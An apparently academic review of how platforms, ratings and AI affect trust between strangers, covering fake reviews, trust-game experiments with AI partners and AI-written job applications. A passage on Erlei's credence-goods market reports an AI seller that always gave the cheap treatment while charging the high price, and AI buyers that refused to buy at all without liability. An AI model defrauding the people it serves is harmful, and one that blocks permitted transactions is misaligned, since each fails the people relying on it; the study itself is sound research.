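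The researchers argue that ratings inflate because raters don't want to harm the person they rate. Suppose most drivers on a ride-hailing service have 4.7 stars out of 5. A passenger who thinks a ride was just fine would like to give four stars, but four is now a bad mark and the driver might lose work, so she gives five. When many passengers do this, the average rises to 4.8, and a driver with 4.7 begins to look doubtful. The researchers tested this idea when one marketplace introduced a new feedback system. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, and scores began to inflate once it became public.

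Inflated ratings no longer separate good drivers from excellent ones, but they may still exclude dangerous ones, which is about all a licence does. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) is more optimistic about what ratings reveal. Using eBay's data, it fits a model of how buyers learn and leave ratings, and calculates that after 25 transactions a seller's record identifies the seller's type correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. That result depends on the model being right about who leaves a rating and why, and the first few customers still have little record to go on.

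Fear of retaliation also pushes scores up. On early eBay, buyers and sellers could rate each other, so a buyer who complained risked a complaint in return. Resnick and colleagues report that buyers received negative ratings 2 per cent of the time and sellers 1 per cent, even though sellers ran little risk because they could wait for payment. Some of the negative ratings of buyers may have been revenge, although others surely went to bidders who never paid. A platform can weaken the threat by hiding both ratings until both sides have written them, as Airbnb does.

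Many unhappy customers leave no rating at all. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) used eBay's internal records to build a measure of seller quality that treats a buyer's silence as a mildly bad sign. They then moved better sellers up the search results in a controlled experiment and found benefits. They also argue that a buyer may blame eBay as a whole for one bad purchase, which is the kind of damage Giddens expected at access points. The careless seller bears only a small part of that loss, so the platform has its own reason to police sellers more strictly than they would police themselves.

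Some sellers buy their ratings. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into private online groups where Amazon sellers recruited people to buy a product and review it favourably in return for compensation. A rule that only real customers may write reviews does not stop this, because the reviewers do buy the product. The researchers recorded which products sellers promoted this way and tracked their ratings, prices and sales ranks.

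*The Market for Fake Reviews* found that sellers bought reviews for a wide range of products, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. The products' average ratings rose briefly. Sellers might also cut prices when they buy reviews, so higher sales alone wouldn't prove that the reviews worked. The study used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to help isolate the effect of ratings, and found that manipulation increased sales substantially. Genuine buyers' reviews eventually correct an inflated rating, but by then some of those buyers have paid for a bad product.

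### Bodó's argument about technologies that mediate trust

A platform that vouches for millions of strangers needs to be trustworthy itself, and the legal scholar Balázs Bodó doubts that anyone can show that it is. He begins *Mediated trust* (2021) with a claim close to Shapiro's about guardians. He argues that modern societies made their institutions trustworthy by organising distrust of them, for instance by surrounding banks with auditors and regulators.

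Bodó next argues that digital technologies now produce trust themselves. They collect reputations, as eBay does, fix rules in software, or find patterns in large amounts of data, as a search engine does when it ranks pages. These technologies operate across borders and change quickly, while the older checks mostly belong to nation states and assume that institutions change little from year to year. Bodó concludes that the new mediators are only weakly connected to those checks.

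Without outside checks, users would have to judge a mediator for themselves. Bodó finds an obstacle to judging each of the three qualities in a standard model of trust: ability, benevolence and integrity.

Users can't easily judge a platform's ability from experience, because the software changes and gives different people different results. If one user gets a good search result today, that is weak evidence that another will get one tomorrow. The company could combine everyone's experiences, but outsiders can't access that data. Good complaints procedures would reassure users, but they need human staff, and Bodó argues that a company built to grow through automation will try to minimise spending on them.

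A platform's benevolence towards its users is doubtful because it also answers to shareholders, who can sell their shares, advertisers, who can withdraw their money, and governments, which can pass laws. Users often pay nothing directly and have little say, and leaving may cut them off from everyone they deal with there. The platform also knows far more about them than they know about it. Bodó thinks their trust is therefore closer to religious faith than to calculation.

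Integrity requires some shared values. A company that operates worldwide encounters conflicting values, and one that sets out to disrupt existing institutions attacks the expectations by which people would normally judge it. Bodó concludes that at best nobody can establish whether these mediators are trustworthy, and at worst people have no reason to trust them.

### Refunds, regulation and competition

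Refunds partly solve the problem of having to trust the platform itself. A buyer doesn't need to know whether eBay is benevolent if eBay loses money whenever it lets a cheat through. Bodó concedes that marketplaces protect users from some obvious frauds, but objects that users have little recourse when a platform fails to check people properly. This objection is stronger for Airbnb than for eBay, because a refund makes up for a missing postcard but not for an assault by a host whose past the platform never checked. The company that promises the refund also usually decides whether the customer deserves one.

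That decision is rarely final, though. A buyer may be able to ask her card company to reverse the payment, and she can go to court. Platforms depend on banks and contract law, so they are less detached from older institutions than Bodó's argument suggests.

Regulation has also grown since Bodó wrote. As *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* explains, a 2022 European Union law requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include illegal content and threats to elections, public health and fundamental rights. This is the kind of organised distrust that he wanted. But the categories are broad, and a platform could do a lot about disinformation without making its seller ratings more accurate.

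*Trust in the digital society* (Bodo, Engelmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that Europeans' trust in Facebook depended on confidence in their own ability to avoid harm and on faith in its parent company, Meta, but hardly on regulators' efforts. Law can still support trust without users noticing it. Inside the companies, "trust and safety" teams are supposed to protect users, but *Trust and Safety*, a study based on interviews with their staff, found that the teams lacked visibility, resources and authority, and that many companies were giving the work lower priority.

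Competition between platforms helps only if users can leave. A seller with 2,000 good ratings on one marketplace starts from zero on another. Freelancers' scores matter even more now, because AI can write a convincing application and some employers rely on scores as a result. *Dis/Trust and data-driven technologies* (Duenas-Cid and Calzati, 2023) cites research on freelancers and clients who met through a platform and then went around it. Working together had given them process-based trust, so they needed the intermediary less. Strangers depend on the platform most and are therefore the least able to punish it by leaving.

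Bodó's claim that nobody can establish a mediator's trustworthiness is too strong. The postcard experiment tested eBay's ratings from outside, and research assistants who had not seen Amazon's software caught sellers there buying reviews. Such tests are slow and rare, and some questions need the company's cooperation, as Nosko and Tadelis's did. But evidence about older institutions is also incomplete, and Shapiro's regress applies to auditors as much as to platforms. van Dijck (2021), in *Governing Trust in European Platform Societies*, concedes that public values never prevailed over commercial ones in capitalist societies. Bodó's article also omits the cases he had studied, so it gives reasons to expect trouble but doesn't measure how much there is. His argument is most convincing as a claim about degree, that platforms grew faster than the bodies that check them.

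Some programmers tried to avoid relying on any company by using blockchains. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and check according to fixed rules, so that no single operator can change it. A program on it can release a payment automatically when a condition is met, but it can't check whether a postcard is torn. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2025), in *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?*, list founders, developers, exchanges and the large groups that validate transactions as people who still influence the system, and argue that blockchains move the problem of trust without removing it. Bodó and Weigl (2025), in *The Frameworks of Trust and Trustlessness Around Algorithmic Control Technologies*, judge that the "trustless" revolution has yet to happen after more than a decade of attempts.

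### Who ends up with the risk

Bodó has since changed the emphasis of his theory. In *Governance by trust mediators in the digital society*, Bodó, Weigl and Araujo (2026) review recent research in six domains and argue that digital mediators create new risks and vulnerabilities and redistribute old ones. They ask how mediators succeed in absorbing risk as well as how they fail. The article mainly adds a way of sorting existing evidence.

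Platform safeguards can protect one side of a transaction by shifting risk to the other. When Airbnb holds a guest's payment, the guest is less likely to lose money to fraud, but an honest host has to wait to be paid. A generous refund policy protects buyers but exposes sellers to buyers who lie about what arrived. Ratings protect passengers from bad drivers but expose drivers to unfair ratings from passengers. Platforms also bring risks that hardly existed before, such as the theft of millions of customers' identity documents from one company. A platform can therefore succeed at increasing trade between strangers while some of its users carry more risk than they used to.

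### From platforms to AI

If AI follows the same path, people will start relying on it well before anyone has shown it deserves trust, especially where a company covers ordinary losses. The camera buyer with a refund has moved some of her trust from the seller to the marketplace. Someone whose AI agent books a bad hotel may likewise care less about how the agent chose it than about whether the agent's maker will pay for the mistake.

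Ratings of AI agents would attract the same manipulation as ratings of sellers, and agents that choose products by reading reviews could be misled by reviews that sellers paid for. This could do more harm than when shoppers read reviews for themselves, because some of those shoppers are suspicious, whereas a seller who learns to fool an agent used by a million shoppers can mislead all of them.

Rating inflation may be less of a problem for chatbots. Filippas and colleagues attribute it to raters' reluctance to harm sellers, and people may feel less guilty about giving one star to a chatbot than to a driver who could lose his job.

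The comparison with eBay works less well when users can't judge what they received. The postcard buyer can see that a card is torn, but a patient whose chatbot wrongly tells her that a mole is harmless may not find out for years. Until then, she may give the chatbot five stars for being quick and kind. A refund would be almost worthless to her. This is partly why medicine relied on licences and professional training, which ratings never replaced.

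A seller's record is also useful because the same person usually makes the next sale. A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and the old model's record may be a poor guide to the new one. But AI systems are easier to check than people in one respect, because researchers can ask a chatbot the same thousand questions before and after an update, which no licensing board can do with a doctor.

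## 2015 to 2026: experiments on trusting machines as advisers and partners

Statistical formulas usually predict more accurately than human forecasters, yet people often choose the human. Psychologists were trying to explain why well before ChatGPT. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people avoided an algorithm most after seeing it make predictions, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

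Four years later, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes "algorithm appreciation" as people being more likely to follow identical advice when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person. Experiments on advice often measure how far the advice moves someone's estimate. Suppose a woman guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, hears a human adviser say 140 and settles on 120. She has moved 20 of a possible 40, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. If she would have settled on 130 had she thought the advice came from a computer, she would have given it a weight of 0.75.

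### When people prefer the machine

The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues found the strongest aversion among people who had seen the algorithm err, and someone who receives a single piece of advice may have seen no errors. The task also matters. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, argues that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and that the task doesn't need to be tailored to an individual. If either condition fails, they prefer the human. The researchers tested this on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, and had coders rate how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much personal tailoring the task needed. According to MIT Sloan, people tended to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting.

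A patient might therefore accept a machine's opinion on whether a mole looks cancerous but want a person to decide what to do about it, because she thinks her case is unusual. Better AI would change her view of its capability but might not change her belief that her case is unusual.

Across all tasks, the average preference for humans is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that responses to AI were, on average, 0.21 standard deviations less favourable than responses to humans. If responses follow a bell curve, the typical response to AI falls at about the 42nd percentile of responses to a human. They argue that resistance to AI changes quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

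*A race to belief* (2025) looked for a general prejudice against machines by modelling how people choose between an AI and a human informant. In the model, people gradually accumulate evidence for each informant until they have enough to choose one. Participants started almost neutral, then moved quickly towards the AI on factual questions and towards the human on social ones. This suggests that the type of question influences people's choice more than a fixed dislike of machines does.

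Most of this research concerns accuracy. A sales forecast may be wrong, but the algorithm does not benefit from misleading its user. Trust is harder when the other party could profit at one's expense, and economists use a standard game to study that situation.

### The trust game

In the classic trust game, which *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* describes, one player receives some money and decides how much to send to another. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the other player decides how much to return. If she starts with 100 points, sends x and gets back y, she ends with

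100 − x + y

She therefore gains from sending money only if y is greater than x, so the other player must return more than a third of the tripled sum. If she sends 60, he receives 180. She finishes with 130 if he returns 90, but with 80 if he returns 40. In a single anonymous game, he is also free to keep everything.

Suppose the sender expects the other player to return either half of the tripled sum or nothing. If she sends x, she gains 0.5x in the first case and loses x in the second. By Coleman's condition, she should send it only if she thinks the chance of getting half back is above two-thirds (1 / 1.5).

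The amount sent is an imperfect measure of trust, because a generous player may send money only to make a stranger better off. This becomes a serious problem when the partner is a machine. People may send a machine less money because they expect it to cheat, or because they see no point in being kind to software.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, reduced this problem by having ChatGPT play on behalf of a real participant, who received the winnings. Their experiment, with 3,552 people, included a trust game in which players simply chose whether to trust. They trusted a human decision-maker 74 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 62 per cent of the time. They also returned less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them. Afterwards they rated the AI as less trustworthy than humans, but they also said they cared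 less about equality when it decided for the other person. The 12-percentage-point gap therefore probably reflects less goodwill as well as less trust.

When players didn't know whether a human or ChatGPT had made the decision, they behaved much as they did towards humans. Yet they expected others to delegate, and participants did delegate about 41 per cent of such decisions. That expectation should have made players who distrusted the AI a little more cautious, but they reacted only when a label told them an AI was involved.

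The penalty isn't universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. They played a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. The Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans, while the Japanese treated both alike. In the repeated trust games of *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025), people trusted AI and humans about equally at first, then invested more with the AI. They were also more willing to keep investing with the AI after a loss, which looks like the reverse of what Dietvorst and colleagues found. Perhaps people see a human's failure to repay as betrayal and a machine's as bad luck, but see a machine's wrong forecast as proof that it is broken.

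### Learning which partners pay

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which people chose between human and AI partners. One player, the selector, had 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. The selector could first send both candidates a question, and both replied. The chosen candidate received 30 points and returned some of them. Players met in groups of 15, and in the mixed groups five of the ten candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The studies had 975 human participants.

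The bots were much better partners. In the first study they returned 19.1 points on average, so a selector who chose one made a profit of about 9 points. Human candidates returned 11.4, which left a profit of less than 1.5. The bots also kept their promises more reliably and wrote messages more than twice as long. A selector who always picked the longer reply would have chosen a bot in 95 per cent of the rounds that offered one.

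Selectors who didn't know which candidates were bots failed to take advantage of the bots' generosity. They chose humans 45 per cent of the time and bots 41 per cent. Humans who disappointed them lowered their expectations of all candidates, and generous bots raised those expectations, so they expected too much of humans and far too little of bots.

In the second study, some groups saw a label showing whether each candidate was a bot or a human. In the first two rounds, selectors in these groups chose bots 36 per cent of the time and humans 53 per cent. They did not expect the bots to return less, so they can't have been avoiding them because they thought them less trustworthy. They may have preferred to deal with a person. But the label also let them learn about bots and humans separately, and in the second half of the game they chose bots 54 per cent of the time and humans 39 per cent.

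The third study lasted 18 rounds instead of 10 and confirmed the reversal. In groups without labels, selectors increasingly kept their points and dealt with nobody. Selectors with the least accurate expectations were the most likely to withdraw. This result is the closest to erosion in these experiments, because people stopped depending on strangers without turning to another source of trust. But the third study had no all-human groups, so we can't tell from it whether people would also have withdrawn from a long game without bots.

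Partners were anonymous and changed every round, so selectors never built up a history with a particular bot. They learned instead that bots in general paid well. That generalisation was safe in this experiment because every bot ran on the same company's model, and nobody had told it to make money at the selector's expense. A shopper who has learned to trust her own helpful assistant could make a serious mistake by extending that trust to a seller's bot.

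### The cost of an AI label

An earlier experiment gave less reason to expect people to overcome their suspicion. Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a bot that was better than humans at getting its partners to cooperate. That advantage disappeared when players knew they faced a bot, according to Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*. The researchers had hoped that players would eventually appreciate the bot. "Sadly, we failed at this goal," Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. A field study by Luo and colleagues (2019), cited in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), found that a chatbot sold as well as a professional salesperson, but purchases fell when it disclosed that it was a machine.

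Bots behave differently from people, which makes it hard to separate the effect of an "AI" label from the effect of the bot's behaviour. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated the label's effect by having humans make every decision. They put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points over ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Players saw each opponent labelled "Human" or "AI" but didn't know their own label.

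In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less per round. When a human-labelled player faced one opponent of each kind, they opened by offering the "human" 3.3 points and the "AI" 2.4. The gap came more from worse terms than from exclusion, since "AI" players joined 83.5 per cent of final agreements, compared with 88.2 per cent for "humans". The gap hardly changed over ten rounds, and it was about as large when the instructions said that the AI acted for a human, although the estimate for that comparison does not rule out a modest difference.

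Bargaining measures how people treat a partner more than whether they trust one, but the result matters for anyone who sends an agent to negotiate. A tenant's agent might be offered worse terms than the tenant would get in person, even if it bargains as well. The selectors who came to prefer bots probably did so because they discovered that bots paid more, whereas the "AI" players in the bargaining game had nothing extra to offer.

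Giddens thought that a doctor's or a flight attendant's demeanour sustained trust in the system behind them, and companies design chatbots to seem warm and human. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement and Trust Globally*, tested whether such design increases trust, using 2,400 participants in six countries. Each participant chatted with a version of GPT-4o for at least four minutes, mostly about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a name, a human emoji and an informal style, replied at varying speeds, and showed empathy. Participants then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to their chatbot.

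Participants found the humanlike version more human and sent it more messages, but entrusted it with almost exactly as many points as the most machine-like one. The humanlike design also did not change their ratings of the chatbot's competence. Manner may still affect trust when it changes how well disposed a partner seems. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* used a trust game in which the researchers made partners seem either much friendlier and more trustworthy or much less so, and found that low perceived warmth reduced trust in AI agents. The chatbot experiment also used only a four-minute chat about cooking, so its results may not apply to a consultation about a biopsy.

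### An expert market with AI sellers

Players in a trust game see what they get back, but a patient whose dermatologist removes a mole may never know whether it needed to come off. Economists call this kind of service a credence good, meaning that the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer can't judge what she got. Most of the work of trust intermediaries concerns credence goods. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) built a market for these goods with AI on the selling side.

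Each market had four buyers and four sellers, whom the paper calls experts. A buyer's problem was equally likely to be big or small, and she didn't know which. She received 10 points if it was solved and nothing if it wasn't. Sellers could diagnose the problem perfectly and at no cost. They could then provide an expensive treatment, which cost them 6 points and solved either problem, or a cheap one, which cost them 2 points and solved only the small problem. They posted a price for each treatment in advance. A buyer could pick a seller or stay at home and keep 1.6 points, but if she picked a seller, she had to accept the treatment and pay.

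Sellers could cheat in three ways. They could give the cheap treatment for a big problem, give the expensive treatment for a small one, or charge for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. Erlei ran the market under three sets of rules:

- With no rule, sellers could do all of these things.
- Under verifiability, buyers could see which treatment they received, so sellers had to charge the matching price.
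- Under liability, sellers had to solve the problem, though they could still overcharge.

With no rule, a purely selfish seller always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The buyer then has a 50% chance of getting 10, so her expected result is 5 minus the higher price. Since prices are whole numbers, she should stay at home unless that price is 3 or less. Under liability she is sure to get 10 minus the price, so she does better buying than staying at home at any price up to 8.

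About 300 Americans played as sellers and about 300 as buyers in the all-human market. In another version, human buyers faced sellers run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. Erlei told the model that its only goal was to maximise the seller's earnings. Some copies had only these instructions, while others also had data from 300 earlier interactions, either between AIs or between humans. About 200 buyers faced each version. They knew that the seller was an AI and that another person would receive its earnings.

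The table compares human sellers with some of the AI versions. Earnings are totals for the four people on each side of a market. Four buyers who all stayed at home would earn a total of 6.4.

| Rule | Seller | Buyers who chose a seller | Buyers' earnings | Sellers' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Human | 66% | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| None | AI, instructions only | 44% | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Verifiability | Human | about two-thirds | 8.6 | 3.2 |
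| Verifiability | AI, shown human data | about two-thirds | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Liability | Human | 78% | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Liability | AI, instructions only | 78% | 7.6 | 12.4 |

Without a rule, buyers trusted human sellers more than is sensible if sellers are purely selfish, and they earned slightly more as a result. Most human sellers were honest even though they would never meet the buyer again, but about 30 per cent intended to cheat at least one buyer. The AI always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. The version that worked from instructions alone charged 5, which gave buyers an expected result of zero, so buyers who stayed out of the market were right to. Erlei interprets the drop from 66 to 44 per cent as a loss of trust, but that loss protected buyers, who would have been poorer if they had trusted the AI as much as they trusted people.

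Under verifiability, buyers' caution did not protect them. The AI that had seen human data charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, so it made a profit of 2 either way and had no financial reason to give the wrong treatment. Human buyers often take equal profits as a sign of honesty, and about two-thirds of buyers chose a seller, as many as in the human market. A buyer could have expected to gain 4 points from an honest seller at those prices, but the AI gave everyone the cheap treatment, which reduced the expected gain to 1. A version without the human data charged 7 for the expensive treatment, one point less, yet attracted fewer buyers.

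Under liability, buyers chose AI sellers as often as human ones, because they no longer had to guess whether the seller would solve their problem. But the AI that worked from instructions alone charged a high price of 8, and its owners earned more than twice as much as human sellers did.

### Letting sellers choose the AI's goals

Erlei also let human sellers delegate their pricing and treatment decisions to the model, and a large majority did. Even more delegated when they could also choose the model's goal. A small majority of these sellers told it to consider the buyer's earnings, either by maximising both sides' combined earnings or by treating both fairly.

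This helped buyers only if they could see the goal. Another 610 buyers took part in four versions of the market. With no rule in force, buyers who could see the goal each seller had chosen bought 80 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for those who could not. The share of buyers who picked a selfish AI was 53 per cent when goals were hidden and 11 per cent when they were visible. With no rule, the market captured 74 per cent of the possible gains when buyers could see the goals and about 52 per cent when they could not.

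Disclosure can also reduce trade, and should do so when it reveals bad news. When every AI was selfish, 70 per cent of buyers bought without being told this, compared with 56 per cent of those who were told. Sellers earned the most when their AI was selfish and buyers didn't know, so they had little reason to volunteer the information.

The buyers could believe the disclosures because the experimenter, acting as what Shapiro calls a guardian of trust, made sure they were true. Erlei acknowledges that in an ordinary market every seller would claim to run a considerate AI, so buyers would learn nothing from the claim. Someone would have to inspect the system and punish false statements.

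The cheating may not carry over to newer models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two years old and Erlei instructed it to be selfish in the market with human buyers. It also tended to cheat with no stated goal, but only in simulations where AIs played both sides. The AI buyers in those simulations were more cautious than the human buyers, and none of them bought anything unless sellers were liable, whatever the seller's goal. An agent that behaved like this would protect a person from fraud but would also keep them from getting expert services, such as a dermatologist's.

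### Whether following advice helps

A chatbot that advises a patient has no treatment to sell her, so the main danger is that it is wrong or that she misuses its advice. Yasseri and colleagues report that people accept AI less readily in healthcare than in tasks that look like calculation. Yet many Americans already ask AI about their health, so reluctance in an experiment evidently does not reliably predict what people do when they have a health concern.

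People often fail to get the full benefit of good advice. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised by Yasseri and colleagues, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The losses came in making decisions, and the gains were larger in creating content.

Suppose a chatbot correctly says whether a mole needs a doctor's attention in 80 cases out of 100. A user who always follows it is right 80 times. Another user overrules it 20 times but can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On average, she overturns 16 right answers and corrects 4 wrong ones, so she is right only 68 times. Overruling the chatbot improves her accuracy only if more than half of the answers she rejects are wrong, and a patient without medical training may not be able to pick out the wrong answers that reliably.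 Some mistakes are also more serious than others, since ignoring one correct warning about a melanoma could do more harm than a dozen needless visits to the doctor.

Better-informed buyers don't necessarily get better treatment from experts. Erlei cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) in which online ratings improved the service customers received, but customers' ability to diagnose their own problem didn't. A patient who arrives with a chatbot's diagnosis may therefore still be sold an operation they don't need.

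Some evidence also suggests that advice from software can replace older grounds for trust. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2024) ran a randomised trial of digital advice in health insurance. According to Erlei's summary, the advice mostly displaced the influence of brands and reputation on what people would pay, though its effects differed between groups of consumers. This looks like a shift of trust from the insurer's name to the adviser, but it could equally be reliance, since a customer may accept a recommendation because comparing dozens of plans is tedious.

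### Checking as a measure of trust

People can rely on an AI without trusting it. For example, a seller may let an AI set his prices only because it earns him more. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring trust by how much people check what their partner does. On this view, someone who trusts a partner stops spending resources on monitoring them.

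In their mathematical model of repeated dealings, a player checks her partner every round until good behaviour has outnumbered bad by a set threshold. After that she cooperates and checks only with a small probability p in each round. If she catches the partner cheating, she goes back to checking every round.

Suppose she deals with a partner 50 times, has a threshold of 5 and then checks one time in ten. With an honest partner she makes about 9.5 checks instead of 50, namely the first 5 and a tenth of the remaining 45. The risk is a partner who behaves well for five rounds and then cheats. The expected number of rounds in which he exploits her before she notices is

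(1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)) / p

where r is the total number of rounds and θ is the threshold. With these numbers it comes to 9.9. If she checked half the time, it would be 2, but she would make about 27 or 28 checks on an honest partner. An update that made a chatbot less accurate could catch her out in the same way.

In simulations where successful strategies spread, this kind of trust supported cooperation most when the temptation to cheat was large. It also helped when partners sometimes made honest mistakes, because players who weren't checking on their partners didn't retaliate. The study defines trust and offers a theory of why it might be useful, but it had no human participants, so it doesn't estimate how much people trust AI.

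The measure would suit AI well, because a company could record how often users open the sources a chatbot cites. But people also fail to check when checking is difficult. A patient who leaves a pathology report unread because she can't understand it isn't showing trust. A useful experiment would make checking easy and raise the stakes. If people still checked less than they would with a human adviser of equal accuracy, that would be good evidence of trust. The experiment wouldn't work for a credence good, because the buyer can't check its quality.

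### What a laboratory partner lacks

Participants in all these experiments also trust the researchers to pay them, enforce the rules and keep them from serious harm, but the results leave this trust out. A player who sends 60 points to a stranger risks a few pounds at most, and the institution running the study has already limited the other risks. Coleman's L, the potential loss, is therefore tiny, and people may take risks with points that they would never take when choosing treatment for a tumour.

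The human partners are also unlike the professionals whom AI might replace. An anonymous player in a trust game has no licence to lose, no insurer and no colleagues who might report him. People who come to prefer a bot to such a stranger might not prefer it to a licensed dermatologist. The preference for humans found in other experiments is also hard to apply to professionals, because it might grow when the human has a licence, or disappear when a large company promises to pay for its AI's mistakes.

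Erlei's market is the exception, because it compares human and AI sellers with and without a guarantee. Buyers avoided the AI when they had to rely on its honesty, but accepted it as readily as a human when the rules forced it to solve their problem. This is a simple form of institution-based trust. But the experiment enforced the rule perfectly, so a liable seller could not leave a big problem untreated. Outside the experiment, liability usually comes after the harm, and it compensates only a patient who discovers the mistake, can prove it and finds someone with the money to pay.

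## 2022 to 2026: what AI-written applications do to hiring signals

Employers have to choose among strangers who supply much of the evidence about themselves. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to produce a fluent cover letter tailored to a job in seconds. If cover letters stop helping employers identify good applicants, employers may rely more on universities, licensing boards, past customers and others who can vouch for applicants. AI would then increase the demand for trust intermediaries in hiring.

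### Why a cover letter can be informative

The economist Michael Spence explained in "Job Market Signaling" (1973) how something applicants do for themselves can be credible evidence about them. A signal, in this sense, is an observable sign of quality that weaker applicants find harder to produce. Spence's main example was education. An employer can learn something about an applicant from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as weaker students would have found the degree too hard to be worth the effort.

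The same logic applies to cover letters. Suppose a letter tailored to the job raises an applicant's chance of winning a £200 job by 5 percentage points, which makes the letter worth £10. A strong applicant sees at once what the job needs and writes the letter in time she values at £4. A weak applicant would have to look everything up, which would take £15 worth of his time, so he sends a standard letter. If an AI tool cuts the cost to a few pence for each of them, both will send a tailored letter.

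In practice, some strong applicants don't write tailored letters and some weak ones do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one applicant in five is strong, and that 80 per cent of strong applicants and 20 per cent of weak ones write a tailored letter. Among 100 applicants, 16 strong ones and 16 weak ones do so, so an applicant with a tailored letter has a 50 per cent chance of being strong. If AI raises the shares to 95 and 90 per cent, 19 strong applicants and 72 weak ones send tailored letters, and the chance falls to 19 in 91, or about 21 per cent. Choosing at random would give 20 per cent. An employer who interviews ten applicants with tailored letters would meet about five strong ones before AI and about two after it, even though the average letter has improved.

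Knowledge at Wharton's *AI is killing the cover letter* points out that letters can also show interest in a job. Someone who spends an evening on one application probably wants that job, but using software to send fifty in an evening shows very little interest in any of them.

### What happened on Freelancer.com

Two studies use records from Freelancer.com, a marketplace where employers post small jobs and workers bid for them with a price and a short letter. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each addressed the particular job.

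Before ChatGPT, the letters worked much as Spence's theory predicts. Employers valued a letter that scored one standard deviation higher as much as a bid about $26 lower, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote better letters and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers took only about a minute and a half on average to read the job post and write the letter, but even that little effort can separate applicants if many of them won't make it.

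By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement in a letter was worth only about $15, and a better letter no longer predicted whether the worker would do the job well. Time spent on the application still predicted that, but employers can't see it. The letters' scores varied more than before, but employers could learn little about the workers from the differences. Meanwhile, the value of a better reputation on the platform, measured the same way, rose from about $28 to $46.

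In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied the months around 19 April 2023, when Freelancer.com launched a tool that writes a tailored cover letter at one click. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for more than 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Only workers on certain paid plans got the tool, and employers couldn't see who had or used it.

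This let the researchers compare how letters changed for workers with and without access. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so they had to assume that its effect had settled by the time the tool arrived. Using the tool raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had written the most generic letters improved the most, which makes letters less informative. Access also seemed to raise a worker's chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by about 5 per cent, but this estimate did not hold up in robustness checks.

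Employers soon adjusted, and the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 per cent after the launch. Before the launch, around 7 per cent of applications got a callback, and a letter one standard deviation more tailored raised the chance of one by about half a percentage point. Afterwards, it raised the chance by about a quarter of a point. The fall began in the first month and was larger among employers who had hired on the platform before. The link between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which the platform calculates from past jobs and reviews, grew by 22 per cent.

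These market-wide figures compare the months before and after the launch, so they may include the effect of workers' growing use of ChatGPT. The shift towards reputation also appeared only in callbacks, and the link between reputation and final offers did not detectably change. Galdin and Silbert's data cover a longer period and do show employers giving reputation more weight when they hire, so the shift is more likely to be real.

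Employers also discounted letters written without the platform's tool. The link between these letters and callbacks fell by 36 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for letters written with the tool. Some workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead. But employers who can't tell the two kinds of letter apart have to be more sceptical of both, so a worker who still writes her own letters gets less credit for the effort.

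### Why the simulation looks worse than the rollout

Cui and colleagues found no detectable change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. Bids and wages also stayed steady. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers made up for cover letters becoming a weaker signal by relying on work histories.

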